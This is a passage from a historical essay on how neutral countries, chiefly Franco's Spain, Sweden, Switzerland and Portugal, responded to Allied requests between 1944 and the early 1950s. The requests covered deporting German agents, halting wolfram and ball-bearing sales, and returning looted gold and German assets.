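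By October 1947 the resolution's sponsors were calling it a failure. The Ukrainian delegate complained in the UN General Assembly's *Hundred and second Plenary Meeting* (1947) that many war criminals were still free, and blamed mainly the United States and Britain. A delegation report in the National Library of New Zealand records Yugoslavia's charge that the Western occupation authorities had handed over very few. The Americans denied neglecting the matter and said their authorities in Italy did not know the whereabouts of one man Yugoslavia wanted. With the Cold War beginning, both sides had reasons to present the facts selectively. Even so, the dispute was about the conduct of UN members in territory they controlled, where compliance should have been easiest.

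Yugoslavia proposed a text that also accused certain states that had applied for UN membership of ignoring the 1946 resolution. El Salvador's delegate, Héctor David Castro, thought it pointless to send recommendations to applicants that a single veto had kept out, since the UN would have little authority with them. He also objected that the text required no evidence. He said that governments in many countries called their political opponents "war criminals", and that a host state should see substantial proof of identity and guilt before surrendering anyone.

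The UN General Assembly partly accommodated him. In *Surrender of war criminals and traitors* (1947), or resolution 170(II), it asked governments to support their requests with enough evidence to establish a prima facie case, meaning one that would justify a trial if unrebutted. The resolution's voting record shows 42 votes in favour, 7 against and 6 abstentions. The Assembly reaffirmed the 1946 text, including its appeal to non-members, but addressed the new recommendations only to members.

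This evidence does not show that either resolution led a non-member to surrender anyone. The delegates who most wanted resolution 3(I) to work did not cite such a surrender in 1947, although one would have strengthened their case against the Western powers. Allied governments did pursue deportations from Spain, but they dealt with Madrid directly, as France had advised.

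## Requests the host's police must carry out: Germans in Franco's Spain, 1944–1947

In 1944 Spain told Britain that it did not intend to give war criminals asylum. Within a year the Allies made the harder request that General Francisco Franco's government find and arrest particular Germans already living in Spain and send them to occupied Germany. Messenger (2011), in *Beyond War Crimes*, follows this request from the first lists to the last, and his figures show that Spain carried out little of it.

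Few of the people on the lists were war criminals in the strict sense. Most were intelligence agents, members of the SS or Nazi Party officials, whom the Allies would have arrested automatically in Germany. Allied documents called them "obnoxious" Germans. The Allies feared that they would keep the Nazi movement alive abroad. Spain had sent troops to fight beside Germany and let German spies work on its soil, and it had more of these people than any other neutral country. Messenger puts Spain's whole German community at about 20,000 at the end of the war, while Collado Seidel (2026), in *Kontinuität unter neuen Vorzeichen*, puts it at about 10,000, including some 2,500 party members.

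### From the lists to the request

In May 1944 Spain agreed, in return for Allied oil, to expel German agents and limit its sales to Germany of wolfram, a tungsten ore. The British and American embassies in Madrid then gave Spain a first list of 222 names.

Spain interned Germans instead of expelling them, and most of those it interned were not the ones the Allies wanted. In December 1944 Hayes, the American ambassador, passed on a Spanish note reporting that the government had ordered the internment of 36 agents at the spa town of Caldas and three more elsewhere. The note also listed 750 German customs guards and officials in a camp at Sobrón, who had worked on the French border until the liberation of France and were of no interest to the Allies. The total number of internees therefore made Spain look more cooperative than it was. Spain also reported expelling 53 agents from North Africa,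 but according to Messenger it had no plans to deport the agents at Caldas.

The spring of 1945 may have been the best time to ask for more. In late May Joseph Grew, the acting American secretary of state, called the recall of German officials "most urgent". Grew (1945), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Caffery)*, warned that Spain and Portugal had both said they wanted these officials to leave promptly but might change their minds if there was a delay. But the Americans wanted the Soviet command to join the recall, and Spain did not receive the main priority list until 12 November.

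Meanwhile, American intelligence officers in Spain received orders in May to list every German whose spying, politics or business had harmed the Allies, and their British colleagues received similar orders. By July the American and British embassies had agreed on a list of more than 1,600 people.

On 10 September 1945 the Allied Control Council, through which the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed Germany, adopted the resolution behind the whole programme. It ordered former German officials and agents in neutral territory to return to Germany, and requested the governments of the countries where they lived to deport them. The order rested on the Council's claim to be the government of Germany, since any government may recall its own officials. In its gazette, the Council likewise declared German diplomatic, consular and commercial officials abroad "hereby recalled"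 (Allied Control Council 1945). However, even an actual German government would have had no authority to order the Spanish police to arrest anyone.

The Council set up an office, the Combined Repatriation Executive, to receive the deportees and work through the four powers' embassies. It covered Afghanistan, Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Tangier and the Vatican. The British Embassy in Portugal (1946) reminded the Portuguese that it had asked for an assurance that they would send back certain Germans, without their consent if necessary, so that the Allies would know how many people to transport.

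### What the Foreign Ministry demanded

In Spain, the Foreign Ministry made the decision. Its minister, Alberto Martín Artajo, was a Catholic politician whom Franco had appointed in July 1945 to improve the regime's image with the victors. The ministry sent its answer on 11 December, and the American embassy was fairly pleased with it. Butterworth (1946), in *The Chargé in Spain (Butterworth) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Spain did not refuse expulsion in principle, admitted that some groups of Germans had no good reason to be in the country, and named 100 people for removal, with more names to follow. He also read the note as Spain's first acceptance that the Control Council could act as Germany's government.

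Spanish officials saw the matter differently among themselves. Messenger quotes an opinion from that December in which the ministry's legal office treated Spain's earlier measures against German assets as unilateral. Spain did not recognise the Council as the German government, because no German state had signed a peace treaty giving up its sovereignty. On this view, former German officials had lost their diplomatic status and become private persons who could seek asylum, and Spain could expel them only if it found them a threat to general security. Spain could therefore make a political choice about whether to cooperate in each person's case.

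The list of 100 was also a smaller concession than it appeared. Messenger describes it as the people Spain was willing to deport out of the 255 the Allies had named, which would be 39 percent. But Butterworth's breakdown suggests that only 42 of the 100 came from the Allies' first and second priorities. If those priorities match the 255 names, Spain had accepted about one in six of the people the Allies most wanted and filled the rest of its list with others.

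The ministry then added conditions. The Control Council's resolution covered anyone who had worked for the German government, so the Allies considered a person's job sufficient proof. Spain insisted on investigating each of the 255 people itself. It would accept only conclusive evidence for Allied accusations that someone had served in the Abwehr (German military intelligence) or the Gestapo (the secret police), and it wanted specific accusations against long-time residents whom it considered "incorporated in Spanish life".

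Spain also wanted exceptions for Germans with ties to the country, above all through marriage. The British replied that the Abwehr had recruited exactly these people during the Spanish Civil War and afterwards, because a businessman with a Spanish wife made a better spy than a stranger. This was a fair objection, but the exemption also addressed real hardship. Collado Seidel (1992) notes in *España y los agentes alemanes 1944-1947* that some of the Germans on the lists had lived in Spain for more than twenty years or had been born there, and that deportation meant leaving their families for a ruined country where they might know nobody. A fair procedure would have needed some way to tell agents from harmless residents, but Spain's gave both the benefit of the doubt.

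Around the turn of the year, the ministry admitted that it had never officially told the Germans concerned that the Control Council had ordered them home. It had told only the former German ambassador, who was himself on the list. J. Howard of the British embassy remarked that the Allies could at least expect some "precision and speed". He thought Spain would send back minor figures and keep a hard core who might leave only if the regime fell.

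### What the police did

After the Foreign Ministry approved a name, the police, who answered to a different minister, still had to make the arrest. In January the ministry thought a fortnight would be enough to assemble passengers for the first flights. By the end of March it had named 75 Germans in Madrid for the airlift, but in the last week of that month the police told the American embassy that they had been unable to arrest anyone. Bonsal (1946), in *The Chargé in Spain (Bonsal) to the Secretary of State*, reported that flights could not go ahead until the police made arrests.

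The British had already experienced this during the war. According to Collado Seidel, they complained for more than a year about a German radio station on a farm in the province of Seville, and gave its exact location. The Spanish Foreign Ministry repeatedly asked the police to investigate, but at one point the police spent days watching a farm with a similar name in the neighbouring province of Huelva.

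Some officers admired Germany and some took bribes. Senior Spaniards also intervened for their friends, in letters that Messenger found in the ministry's files. Luis Carrero Blanco, one of Franco's closest aides, asked for an exemption for a former German naval attaché. A general wrote for an Abwehr agent from Bilbao, citing the man's health and his service in the Condor Legion, the German force that had fought for Franco in the Civil War. The Archbishop of Toledo sent a list of German Catholics. In July 1946 a member of Franco's Council of State told Artajo that the poor Germans' only crime was that their country had failed to finish the atomic bomb in time.

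Germans who lost official protection could turn to a private network. Clarita Stauffer, an official in the women's section of the Falange, Spain's fascist party, collected food and clothes for interned Germans, found them jobs and arranged hiding places. In March 1947 the police released ten internees at her group's request, and the ten went straight to her flat in Madrid. She and a priest also helped wanted men reach Argentina.

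Some of this seems to have annoyed Artajo. He asked the interior ministry to investigate why local police were not carrying out arrest orders, and in November 1946 he wrote that Spain's international position mattered more than anything else. That same month the head of the national police said he had no control over his men in Bilbao and Galicia, where many Germans lived. This may have been true, but it also gave the police chief of a dictatorship a convenient excuse for not making arrests.

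### How many left

| Date of list or count | People the Allies wanted | What Spain did |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 222 agents | Reported orders to intern 39 agents and planned no deportations to Germany |
| November 1945 | 255 priority cases | Named 100 people for deportation, perhaps only 42 of them from the Allies' priorities |
| April 1946 | The same 255 | 70 had left |
| 1945–1947 | About 1,600 in all | Deported about 265 in 1946 and 1947 |
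| 1947 | 104 "hard-core" cases | Deported none |

The main result, in the fourth row, is that Spain deported about 265 of roughly 1,600 people, or 17 percent. On the scale from refusal to full execution, this is a modest degree of partial execution.

The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other Germans went home by choice, though Messenger believes they were few. Collado Seidel, by contrast, writes that hardly anyone went home unwillingly, and that most of the people Spain did force out escaped from internment in Germany and soon returned to Spain. *Repatriation Program* (1947), an American intelligence report of 30 January that the CIA later released, described the programme as being in "complete inertia" and said that returning deportees had badly weakened the Allies' standing with Spanish officials. A count of people put on planes and ships therefore overstates how many Germans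 the programme removed for good.

The Allies drew up the list of 104 in the last row in the autumn of 1947, after the easier cases had gone, so it consisted of people Spain had already declined to give up, in some cases for three years. The fall from 17 percent to zero therefore does not by itself prove that Spain had become less cooperative, but it does show that shortening the list and concentrating on the worst cases did not help.

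Transport explains some of the delay in 1946 but not the final result. Spain said it lacked the means to move people faster. In May the Americans responded by sending a merchant ship. *Not Letting Franco Get Away With It* (Levin, Chronicle, 1946) reported that they gave Franco a month's notice so that he had time to round up the passengers.

### Whom Spain gave up

Spain tended to give up the Germans it valued least, though these were not always the least important. By April 1946, according to Bonsal, 70 of the 255 priority cases (27 percent) had left. Of the roughly 1,400 former officials and 400 agents the embassy was tracking, only 157 (about 9 percent) had gone. High rank therefore did not protect a German from removal, perhaps because the embassies pressed hardest for senior people, whereas having Spanish friends gave much better protection.

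Karl Arnold was a senior agent of the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, and had run the traffic in money and people between Germany and Argentina. He came to Spain only in 1942. After the war he paid a lawyer to get him out of jail, gave the lawyer his official car so that the parole officer would leave Arnold alone, and won over Spanish intelligence officers with a camera and some of the SD's equipment. When he could no longer pay, the lawyer turned him in. The Foreign Ministry had already told the police not to protect him, partly because of an old counterfeiting investigation, and in August 1946 Spain put him on a plane to Germany.

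Otto Hinrichsen had lived in Spain since 1914. He owned a typewriter business in Bilbao, led the Nazi Party in the Basque region, had a Spanish wife and had served with the Condor Legion. His name was on every expulsion list from 1944 to the final list of 104 names. Spain held him at Caldas until the summer of 1946 and could have deported him at any time while he was there. Instead, the Foreign Ministry decided that his place on the lists was an "injustice" and released him. He died in Bilbao in 1982.

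The two cases make it hard to blame weak administration. The police took over a year to deliver Arnold, who was in hiding for part of that time, but they did deliver him. They already had Hinrichsen, so money, training or better files from the Allies would have made no difference to his case.

The Allies made their own exception for Johannes Bernhardt, who had run Sofindus, the company through which Germany traded with Franco's Spain. Reports named him as the head of a Nazi resistance group. According to the intelligence report of January 1947, he was not on the repatriation list because the Allied committee tracing German assets found his help valuable. The embassies also thought that Franco would never give him up. Bernhardt went on receiving visitors in an office building under Allied control and reportedly joked that he enjoyed extraterritorial rights there. The Allies may have been right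 to use him, but exempting him cannot have helped their argument that Spain should make no exceptions for useful Germans.

### Why the pressure faded

The Allies had strong economic leverage over Spain, which depended heavily on imports from Britain and the United States, especially after Germany's defeat. The Americans had already cut off its oil once, in 1944. But for the repatriation programme, the Allies relied on notes, visits and lists. In January 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Control Council to send Spain a formal protest, but Britain and France opposed it. Messenger finds that the Americans never considered the issue worth sanctions or diplomatic isolation.

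The Allies also gave Spain little reason to expect a reward. In March 1946 the United States, Britain and France declared that Spain could not hope for full relations with them as long as Franco ruled it. The Americans also published captured documents on his dealings with Hitler. Artajo told the British and American envoys several times that his help with the Germans had not improved Spain's position and was therefore hard to defend in cabinet. He had an interest in saying so, but Bonsal took the point seriously and told Washington that its attitude to the regime was bound to affect cooperation. In terms of the earlier inequality, the penalty hardly depended on Franco's answer, because the three governments wanted him gone and were likely to be much the same in their hostility whether he deported 50 Germans or 500.

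The Cold War then removed most of what pressure there was. In October 1947 the State Department's planning staff recommended normal relations with Spain, which now looked useful against the Soviet Union, and the government adopted the policy in December. Paul Culbertson, the new American chargé in Madrid, called repatriation "a rather useless point of difference between us and the Spaniards". In 1948 the Americans lifted the travel restrictions on Germans in Spain, and in 1953 the two countries signed an agreement on American military bases. Spain gained by waiting, since delay did it little harm and the Allies stopped asking after two years.

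The Cold War explains only part of the failure. The ministry had set its conditions by January 1946, and the police were failing to make arrests that March, when American policy towards Franco was still hostile.

Messenger accepts that the programme failed in numbers but thinks it mattered anyway, because it showed that the Allies, above all the Americans, meant to remove Nazis from all of Europe, not only Germany. It also let the Allies, who were not prepared to overthrow Franco, test whether he had broken with his old friends. He grants that the danger was greatly exaggerated and that the Nazis in Spain had almost no chance of rebuilding anything.

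His argument explains convincingly why officials put so much work into the lists, but it is weaker as a defence of the request, because Franco largely failed the test and the United States reconciled with him anyway. A better defence is that a few of the deportees provided very valuable intelligence, which a percentage does not measure. Under interrogation in Germany, Arnold described how the SD had worked in Spain and Latin America, and another agent, Walter Mosig, identified businesses in Madrid that still held SD money, including a well-known restaurant.

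### Laval and Degrelle

Spain also had to decide what to do with a few famous fugitives who arrived as the war ended. Pierre Laval had headed France's collaborationist Vichy government. Spain made him leave within months, and he ended up in American custody. The Americans handed him over to France, which executed him in October 1945. Léon Degrelle, who had led the Belgian fascists and commanded a unit of Walloon volunteers in the SS, crash-landed at San Sebastián in May 1945. He had some difficulty staying at first, but he lived in Spain until his death in 1994.

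Both men were easy to find, so policing does not explain the difference. Laval's case was probably more dangerous for Franco, because France was a neighbour and one of the four powers occupying Germany, while Belgium could threaten him much less. Degrelle had also fought on the eastern front, as Spain's own volunteers had. These are inferences from the two men's positions, and two cases cannot settle the matter.

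Laval was the only one of six collaborators who failed to find a lasting refuge. Collado Seidel names four others who reached Spain in the last days of the war, among them Louis Darquier de Pellepoix, who had run Vichy's office for Jewish affairs. Courts at home sentenced all six men to death. A government that wanted to look cooperative could point to Laval's case, and giving up one foreign politician was much easier than arresting hundreds of Germans with Spanish friends.

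### Sweden's handover

Sweden responded very differently when the Soviet Union asked it to hand over soldiers who had fled across the Baltic Sea in German uniform. Most were Germans, and a smaller group came from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed. The government agreed in 1945, and the following winter its police and soldiers put the men on Soviet ships, despite public protests and hunger strikes in the camps.

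The Swedish authorities had a far easier task than the Spanish police. They already held the men in guarded camps and knew their names. The soldiers had arrived only recently, so few of them had Swedish wives, businesses or friends in the cabinet. The Swedish government also made one decision for the whole group, whereas Spain decided hundreds of cases separately, and a general or a bishop could write in support of the German in any of them. Sweden also wanted good relations with the Soviet Union, a powerful neighbour that had just won a war.

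Sweden's compliance was a poor example of how to treat the people concerned. Many of the Baltic soldiers had been conscripts, and they had good reason to fear what the Soviets would do to them. Spain demanded proof against individuals mostly to shield people it liked, but the Baltic soldiers would have benefited if Sweden had demanded it too.

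## Strategic goods and looted assets in neutral countries, 1943–1946

Germany bought ores and machine parts from neutral countries and paid for some of them with gold taken from the central banks of occupied Europe. The Allies also asked the neutrals to stop these sales and later to give up the gold, along with German property on their soil. Here the Allies had more to bargain with, because the neutrals needed oil, rubber and other supplies that reached them only if the Allies let them through their blockade, and several neutrals had money frozen in the United States.

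Most of the figures come from two American government reports of 1997 and 1998, which Under Secretary of State Stuart Eizenstat oversaw. Both draw mainly on American files, so they are a better guide to what Washington knew and wanted than to what neutral cabinets were thinking.

### Spanish wolfram and the oil embargo

Germany needed wolfram, the tungsten ore, for machine tools and armour-piercing shells, and got most of it from Portugal and Spain. According to the State Department's *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Spain* (1998), the Allies estimated that Germany needed at least about 3,500 tons a year and expected its machine-tool industry to nearly stop within three months without the ore.

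The Allies began by buying Spanish tungsten ore to keep it from Germany, a practice known as preclusive buying. In 1941 Britain bought only 32 tons, while Germany took almost all of Spain's output of 700 to 1,000 tons. By 1943 the Allies were buying 3,335 tons. But the competition drove the price from about $75 a ton before the war to $16,800 in 1942, and Spanish mines produced much more. Germany's purchases therefore didn't fall, totaling about 1,000 tons in 1942 and nearly 1,200 in 1943.

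In August 1943 Spain agreed to repay its Civil War debt to Germany in instalments, which Germany would spend on wolfram. The first instalment, in December, was 425 million pesetas, enough for about 1,400 tons at the price Germany had agreed to pay.

Ambassador Hayes had asked Spain in November to stop all wolfram sales to Germany while the two sides negotiated an agreement. He was willing to discuss larger Allied supplies and compensation for the lost revenue, but Spain kept selling. In mid-January 1944 its industry minister, Demetrio Carceller, said Spain could not completely deny Germany a material it wanted so badly and that was so valuable in wartime. The British ambassador then took the matter to Franco, who said only that he did not intend to let Germany buy large stocks quickly. The Allies stopped shipping oil to Spain before the end of January.

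Britain would have let Spain sell Germany 720 tons of ore a year, while the United States insisted on a complete ban. Spain also had some leverage, because by April the Allies were running out of pesetas to buy ore and Spanish banks refused to lend them more. On 2 May Spain agreed to limit its exports to Germany to 580 tons for 1944. Germany had already received 300 tons in January, which left 40 for the months up to June and 240 for the second half of the year. In return, the Allies resumed the oil shipments.

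On paper, Spain's agreement cut Germany's supply to about half of the 1943 level. But the Americans learned from decrypted German messages that Germany had obtained at least 865.6 tons by the end of July. If Spain had kept to the agreement and spread the second-half quota evenly, the figure would have been about 380 tons. The messages also indicated that several Spanish ministers, including Carceller, supported the smuggling. The trade ended only in August, when the border between France and Spain closed.

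The embargo's apparent effect depends on the baseline. Germany received about 94 tons a month from February to July, almost the same as its 1943 average of 99 but more than two thirds below the 300 tons of January 1944. Some of the fall from January was probably due to the embargo, because Germany had just received the money to buy far more than in 1943. However, one month of hurried buying is a poor guide to what Germany would have bought without the embargo. The embargo did produce an assurance in about three months, after Hayes's request had gone more than two months without one.

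Portugal gave way later but more completely. The State Department's *Holocaust Restitution* (1998) puts its wolfram sales to Germany at an average of over 2,000 tons a year. Salazar told the British ambassador in February 1944 that ending these sales would shorten the war, but he defended a neutral's right to sell to anyone and feared that Germany would attack Portuguese ships and cities. The Allies could have threatened to cut off his oil but cared more about getting military bases on the Azores, Portugal's Atlantic islands. In June, after they threatened economic sanctions, he banned wolfram exports to both sides. The ban did the Allies little harm, because they had other sources, and it let him say that he was treating the belligerents equally. Turkey stopped selling Germany chromite, an ore used in making armaments, in April 1944, after the Allies added a threat of economic warfare to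 their purchases.

### Swedish ball bearings

Sweden had a better reason to refuse, because the Allies had already agreed to its exports. In September 1943 it signed an agreement in London with Britain and the United States, which allowed it more oil and rubber in exchange for ending the transit of German soldiers and war material and reducing its exports of iron ore and ball bearings to Germany. The State Department's *Allied Relations and Negotiations With Sweden* (1998) describes how the Americans soon wanted further concessions. Their bombers had suffered heavy losses attacking the German bearing factories at Schweinfurt that August and October, but German industry reorganised and kept producing.

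The main Swedish manufacturer, SKF, supplied up to 70 percent of Germany's imported bearings. Since Germany made nearly 90 percent of its bearings at home, SKF's exports came to roughly 7 percent of what Germany used. SKF also owned the subsidiary that produced most of the bearings made in Germany, but the Swedish government could do little about a factory there.

On 13 April 1944 the American minister in Stockholm, supported by his British counterpart, asked the Swedish government to prohibit the exports, and the Soviet Union made the same request soon afterwards. Sweden refused about a week later, saying that its exports were within the limits of the 1943 agreement. Dingle Foot, a minister in the British government, told the Commons that this was "quite true" (Hansard, 1944). Sweden also said that it had signed a trade treaty with Germany only four months earlier, after consulting the Allies,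 and that breaking it would discredit all its other agreements.

This was a strong argument, and the Americans had limited their own options by telling the British that they did not want to endanger the 1943 agreement either, according to the State Department's *740.00112 European War 1939/10509a*, a telegram from that April. But contracts were probably not Sweden's main concern. In May, Hull told the American military chiefs that the Swedes were convinced that full compliance would bring a German attack. They even suspected the Allies of using the bearings to draw them into the war.

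The Allies therefore approached the company as well. In a telegram of 5 April, *740.00112 European War 1939/10470*, Hull (1944) proposed offering SKF large orders for 1944 and 1945 if it immediately stopped all deliveries to German-held Europe. The Allies might also mention the possibility of blacklisting, which would bar the firm from trading with them. Hull was ready to provide "whatever amount is necessary". In *740.00112 European War 1939/10557*, Crowley and Stone, officials of the Foreign Economic Administration, the American agency for economic warfare, added the condition that SKF also stop supplying machinery and special steels. They had good reason, because the 1943 agreement had not covered the steel used to make bearings. Sweden appears to have undertaken to supply Germany with 30,000 tons of it, which largely made up for the fall in finished bearings.

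The agency sent Stanton Griffis to Stockholm to negotiate. A press report of May 1944, *SWEDISH BALLBEARINGS*, said that he could spend $30 million, but the State Department's history puts his deal at $5 million, for part of SKF's output from June to October. According to the State Department's *740.00112 European War 1939/10–2344* (1944), the Americans also agreed to cover SKF's losses from 12 May to 12 October and to order additional goods worth more than 10 million kronor. The deal reduced deliveries but did not end them. When a member of Parliament asked Foot in June whether he had stopped the deliveries, he answered, "I did not say that" (Hansard, 1944).

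SKF stopped all its bearing exports to Germany in October, but it wanted the Allies to threaten it beforehand. On 6 October Johnson (1944), in *740.00112 European War 1939/10–644*, reported from Stockholm that the company was already preparing to stop on the 12th. SKF and Erik Boheman, a senior official at the Swedish Foreign Ministry, wanted him and his British colleague to first send the company a letter warning of blacklisting, the loss of export markets even after the war, and the seizure of SKF's property in countries under Allied control.

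The threat was credible because Hull had considered taking over Swedish companies in the United States. But SKF had made its decision before the letter was written, so the letter was probably meant to give the company and the government an excuse to show the Germans. In the earlier inequality, such a letter works mainly by lowering O, the harm from offending the other side, and the size of the penalty matters less.

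In November Sweden agreed to end all exports to Germany, including iron ore, and Germany apparently did not retaliate. The purchases, the threats and the German retreat came in the same months, so the evidence cannot show how much each contributed. The retreat was probably necessary, because the Allies had been offering money and mentioning blacklists since April without getting a complete halt.

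Germany may also have had leverage over Sweden. The Local's *Swedish shipments to Nazis may have been ransom for captured Swedes* cites the SS general Gottlob Berger, who told American interrogators after the war that a colleague had proposed freeing a group of imprisoned Swedes in return for ball bearings. Berger said the Swedes were later released. Testimony from a captured SS general is weak evidence for a bargain, but it fits the position of a neutral country that both sides could hurt or reward.

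### Resolution VI and the Safehaven programme

By the spring of 1944 the Americans expected to win the war and worried that Nazi leaders would move money abroad to finance a return to power. They started the Safehaven programme to trace German assets in neutral countries and bring them under control. In July the Allies adopted Resolution VI at the Bretton Woods conference. It asked neutral governments to "uncover, segregate and hold" looted gold and other assets for the authorities of the liberated countries. The resolution followed a January 1943 declaration, in which the Allies reserved the right to cancel transfers of property from occupied territory, and a February 1944 declaration on gold.

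The resolution gave the Allies a common list of requests and gave willing governments a standard to adopt. Sweden used it as such a standard. In September 1944 its parliament expressed support for the programme, and in February 1945 the government began a census of gold and foreign exchange. A control office with more than 80 staff later traced German property throughout the economy. When the Allies explained the resolution in Stockholm in April 1945, Swedish officials supported its principles but were confused about the details.

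Spain did not answer the same request for months after the Allies first presented it in October and November 1944. The US Treasury and the Foreign Economic Administration wanted to make a new supply agreement conditional on Spain's answer. Britain objected because it needed Spanish goods and feared losing the trade, and the Allies did not link the two. They sent another note on 1 May 1945, and Spain froze Axis assets by decree four days later. Germany was about to surrender, which probably explains the speed better than anything in the note.

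Spain again did much less than it had promised. An American official called its census of German assets "a complete farce". Many Spanish firms kept two sets of books, and the government's investigators relied on the false set, which hid German owners. By July 1946 the Allied trustees controlled 278 million pesetas of German property out of an estimated 1,045 million, or 27 percent. Most of this belonged to the trading company Sofindus.

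Resolution VI also did not say who had to return looted gold that had passed through several hands. This omission later became very expensive for the countries Germany had robbed.

### The Washington Accord with Switzerland

After Germany's surrender, the Allies went beyond requests when the Control Council, acting as Germany's government, declared in Law No. 5 that it now owned German property abroad. The neutrals replied that most of this property belonged to private individuals and that a foreign authority could not confiscate it on their territory. Sweden warned that its parliament would probably reject the claim as a violation of private property rights and international law.

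The Allies privately thought the neutrals had a good case. During the talks with Sweden, the British persuaded the Americans that insisting on the law would lead to international arbitration, which the Allies would probably lose. The neutrals' case was weaker for looted gold, because it had mostly belonged to the central banks of occupied countries. The neutrals relied mainly on the claim that they had bought the gold in good faith.

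Switzerland had bought more German gold than any other neutral and insisted on negotiating before the others. Talks opened in Washington in March 1946. The Allies wanted the looted gold and the German property in Switzerland. American officials estimated that the Swiss had received between $185 million and $289 million in looted gold. The Swiss said their central bank had acted properly, and they rejected Law No. 5.

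The Allies' main leverage over Switzerland was financial. In June 1941 the United States had frozen the American assets of Switzerland and other countries in continental Europe, including gold, securities and bank deposits. The Swiss assets were worth more than $1 billion, several times the value of the gold in dispute. The Allies also still had Swiss firms on their blacklists. Delay could therefore hurt Switzerland even if it won the legal argument.

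The two sides signed the Washington Accord on 25 May 1946. Switzerland agreed to pay 250 million francs in gold, about $58 million, and the Allies gave up all further claims to gold that the Swiss central bank had acquired from Germany. The Swiss would sell the property of Germans living in Germany and split the proceeds equally with the Allies. The owners would receive compensation in German currency, which partly met the Swiss objection to confiscation. In return, the United States would release the frozen assets and the Allies would drop the blacklists. The Swiss did not accept any legal obligation and presented the payment as a contribution to rebuilding Europe.

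Switzerland paid the gold, which it could do in a single transfer, but for years it delayed the sale of German property, which required prolonged work by its officials. The State Department's *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets* (1997) follows the dispute into 1950 and 1951, when American withdrawal from the accord was possible. A new settlement in 1952 replaced the equal division with a single Swiss payment of 121.5 million francs, about $28 million. By then the United States had released most of the Swiss assets and had little left to withhold.

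### Gold claimed and gold returned

The amounts recovered varied enormously between countries:

| Country | Looted gold the Allies estimated, traced or claimed | Gold returned | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | $185–289 million estimated | About $58 million | 20–31% |
| Sweden | About $17.7 million claimed | About $14.8 million, in 1949 and 1955 | 84% |
| Spain | $98.7 million estimated, of which $30.3 million traced in Spanish records | $114,329, in 1949 | 0.1% of the estimate |
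| Portugal | $43.1 million claimed | About $4.5 million, in 1959 | 10% |
| Turkey | $3.4 million traced | None | 0% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because an intelligence estimate is usually larger and less certain than a formal claim. American estimates for Portugal, for example, went as high as $106.6 million. The ranking would be much the same on any of these measures.

Sweden returned the largest share even though the Allies had decided not to threaten it with sanctions. The United States and France had been willing to make the threat, but Britain was firmly opposed. The Allied negotiators appealed to Sweden's moral duty to help rebuild Europe. They could also offer to release about $200 million in Swedish assets still frozen in the United States. Under the accord of July 1946, Sweden gave up 275 million of an estimated 378 million kronor in German property, or 73 percent,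 compared with 50 percent in the Swiss accord. Sweden called part of this a "voluntary contribution" and never recognised Law No. 5. More than half of the 275 million went into an account at the Swedish central bank to pay for supplies for Germany, and American critics thought much of the benefit would go to Swedish exporters.

Swedish goodwill also had limits. Sweden missed the March 1948 deadline for returning $8 million in Belgian gold and did not transfer it until December 1949. It resisted a Dutch claim for another $9.7 million until 1955, arguing that it had bought some of the gold before the Allied declaration of January 1943. Dag Hammarskjöld, who chaired the Swedish central bank's board, thought it was too late to plead good faith and that further attempts to avoid paying would look like "casuistry". Sweden eventually returned about 70 percent of the Dutch gold. The Allies could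 cite the declaration as a standard, but Sweden could use its date to argue that earlier purchases did not count.

The gap in Resolution VI determined how much looted gold Spain returned. American investigators found in January 1948 that Spain's foreign exchange institute had acquired 26.8 tons of looted gold, mostly from the Swiss and Portuguese central banks. The Allies held that only the first buyer from Germany had to return such gold, so they asked for just eight bars, weighing 101.6 kilograms, which Spain had bought from a German bank. Spain handed them over, and the Allies stated publicly that Spain had not known the gold was looted. Spain also gave up about $1.3 million in gold from German government offices, but this was German state property and not part of the looted gold claim.

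The United States released over $64 million in Spanish assets as part of the 1948 settlement and then let Spain use its gold as security for American bank loans. In 1951, officials in New York found that the security for one loan included 190 looted gold bars, worth $2.6 million, that Spain had received from German accounts and not declared. Under the Allies' rule, Spain should have returned them, but the Treasury and the State Department decided that Spain had negotiated in good faith and let the loan proceed.

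Portugal contested all but $4.5 million of the Allied claim for gold and refused to give up even that amount without compensation. The United States released Portugal's frozen assets in August 1948, before the gold dispute was settled, and American military chiefs worried that the dispute might endanger their use of the Azores bases. Portugal delivered four tons of gold in December 1959, and West Germany reimbursed Portugal for it. In July 1947, Turkey was willing to return $3.4 million in Belgian gold but would not answer further Allied questions about its holdings. It signed an agreement for $150 million in American aid that month, and the Allies never received the gold.

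### Whether the Allies pressed hard enough

After the wolfram agreement, Hull complained to Hayes that he could have secured a complete ban with full British support, but the British thought their willingness to compromise had produced the agreement. Both claims are hard to test, but the smuggling weakens Hull's. A government that broke a limit of 580 tons would probably have broken a complete ban too, unless the Allies had been ready to stop the oil again.

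The State Department's *Preface* to the 1998 report calls the postwar negotiations "ultimately disappointing". It covers Argentina, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Turkey, and counts $18.5 million in gold returned out of as much as $240 million. (The figures for the individual countries add up to about $19.4 million.) Of more than $475 million in German property, about $100 million went to reparations and refugees. The second comparison understates the Allies' success, because about $200 million of the property was in Argentina, where they had no lawful claim to it. Without Argentina, the share that went to reparations and refugees is about 36 percent.

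The economic historian Eric Golson is more sympathetic to the neutrals. In *The Economics of Neutrality in World War II*, he argues that Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland could not have defended themselves against a great power, so they stayed independent by making themselves useful to both sides. He rejects the common view that their neutrality was merely an excuse to get rich. On this account, harder Allied pressure in 1941 or 1942 might have achieved little, because the neutrals would have feared a German invasion more than losing Allied trade. Refusing to trade with Germany might also have achieved little. The State Department cites the historian Gerhard Weinberg, who concluded that Sweden could not have stopped the war by withholding its iron ore, since Germany had other sources.

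Golson's argument explains the neutrals' caution well up to about 1943. It explains Spain's conduct in 1944 less well, because Spanish leaders had stopped expecting a German invasion by the end of 1943, yet ministers were still helping Germany smuggle wolfram in the summer of 1944. It cannot explain why Sweden took until 1955, and Portugal until 1959, to return gold to countries that Germany had occupied. After Germany's defeat, only the Allies could still punish a refusal, and they had mostly decided not to. W. A. Rudlin, a State Department official, wrote in August 1946 that the Swedish accord was as good as anyone could expect after the department had ruled out sanctions against the neutrals over German assets.

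## International criminal courts and states outside their statutes

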